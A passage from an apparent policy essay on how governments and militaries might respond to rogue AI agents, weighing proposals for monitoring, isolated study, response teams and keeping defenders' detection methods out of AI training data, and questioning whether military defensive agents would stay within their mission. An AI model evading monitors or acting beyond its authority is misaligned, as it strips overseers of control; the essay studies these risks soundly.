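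They want the government to study rogue AI on an isolated machine and to monitor for signs of it. They would also keep details of how defenders detect malicious behaviour out of AI training data, since publishing them is like handing over war plans. Finally, they want dedicated teams with equipment already in place. Buckshot Yankee supports this, because Strategic Command was unprepared even for a simple worm. The authors concede that an uncontrollable AI may be unlikely in the near term, and their own laboratory could benefit from the spending they propose. But preparing for an unlikely disaster still has some value if nobody can improvise a response in time.

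Even if all of this is true, building military agents might make things worse. Each defensive agent is another program that can misread its surroundings, and it would have more authority than most. Rival governments also cannot tell whether an American agent built to disable rogue AI on a foreign server would stop there. They might build similar agents in response, and commanders on both sides would then have less time to check what theirs were doing. Safeguards may help less than hoped. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a model of technology races in which spending on safety can increase the danger because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner, and an army that trusts its kill switch might do the same.

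Generous and colleagues accept part of this objection. They admit that keeping many kinds of attack ready "could invite a destabilizing arms race", although that passage is about deterring other states. Their measures against rogue AI are mostly defensive, and a civilian agency could carry out many of them. They make a persuasive case for monitoring, spare equipment and a trained response team, but their argument lends little support to ECHOTRIBBLE, which the Army wants for use against adversaries.

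The hardest situation would be an agent running on a foreign company's computers. A response team could look like an attacker if it entered without permission, but waiting for permission might take too long. Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing on access beforehand, as they do when they invite Cyber Command's specialists to search their networks. China is unlikely to issue such an invitation, but it could use its new incident channel with the United States to ask for help or explain what it had found.

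### Reasoning from a few famous cases

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics often dismiss such comparisons because AI is software with many uses and private companies lead its development. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely alike. It can supply concepts, help people avoid approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. One approach that failed was the Baruch Plan, the American proposal after the Second World War for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The United States could expect a similar answer if it proposed limits on military AI agents only after building the best ones.

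Using past cases to forecast is harder to justify than using them to warn, because a forecast requires that the same causes are at work and that the earlier cases are typical. Hatz relays other researchers' cautions that history offers no direct counterfactuals, that a lesson may rest on a single case and that the surviving record may be biased. Cyber operations are a closer analogy to AI agents than nuclear weapons are, since cyber operations and AI agents both depend on software that is easy to copy and hard to inspect. But only a few cyber cases are well documented, and people remember them partly because new institutions followed.

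Many incidents led to no new institution. The SolarWinds intrusion of 2020 reached several federal agencies, but no new military command followed. In Craig's data, no new military cyber unit appeared in about nine-tenths of the years that followed a known incident, although some of the countries probably had one already.

The claim that incidents speed up existing plans is also hard to test in hindsight. Defence ministries write so many plans that a historian who looks for an early version of whatever happened next will often find one. A fairer test is to record the plans and their schedules before the next incident.

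### What to watch

The outcomes in the table's middle column would fit the history of the cyber commands. Those in the right column would fit the aftermath of the Morris worm, when officials treated the problem as one of coordination and personal responsibility.

| What to watch | Like the cyber commands | Like the Morris worm |
|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Force recommendations | Voluntary reporting, with most attention on foreign rivals | A legal duty to report, with penalties |
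| Responsibility for rogue agents on civilian networks | Cyber Command or the NSA | A civilian response centre |
| Treatment of developers | Officials use the incidents to justify military spending | A court or regulator penalises a company |
| Army programmes after the next incident | More money or an earlier deadline | No change, or a delay for safety |
| Rules for military agents | Less supervision and no binding limits | A binding rule that a person must approve attacks |

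Companies may well face new duties while military programmes keep growing, since many of the same officials seem to want both. That would support the forecast for armed forces but count against extending it to developers. A reporting law passed in 2027 would be stronger evidence than a recommendation in February, because the law would still apply if the White House changed its position. Democrats, who won majorities in the November elections according to Engadget, could propose one.

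If the Army greatly enlarged Project Griffin or ECHOTRIBBLE within weeks of another break-in and cited the break-in in its budget request, that would be good evidence that the break-in was a catalyst. An increase a year later would be much weaker evidence, since military AI spending would probably grow anyway.

An accident caused by one of the Army's own agents would be an especially good test, because officials could not easily blame a foreign government. If the Army stopped using similar agents until it understood the failure, its response would resemble OpenAI's in August 2026 more than that of the cyber commands. If it kept the agents running and asked for more money to control them, the cyber cases would look like the better guide.
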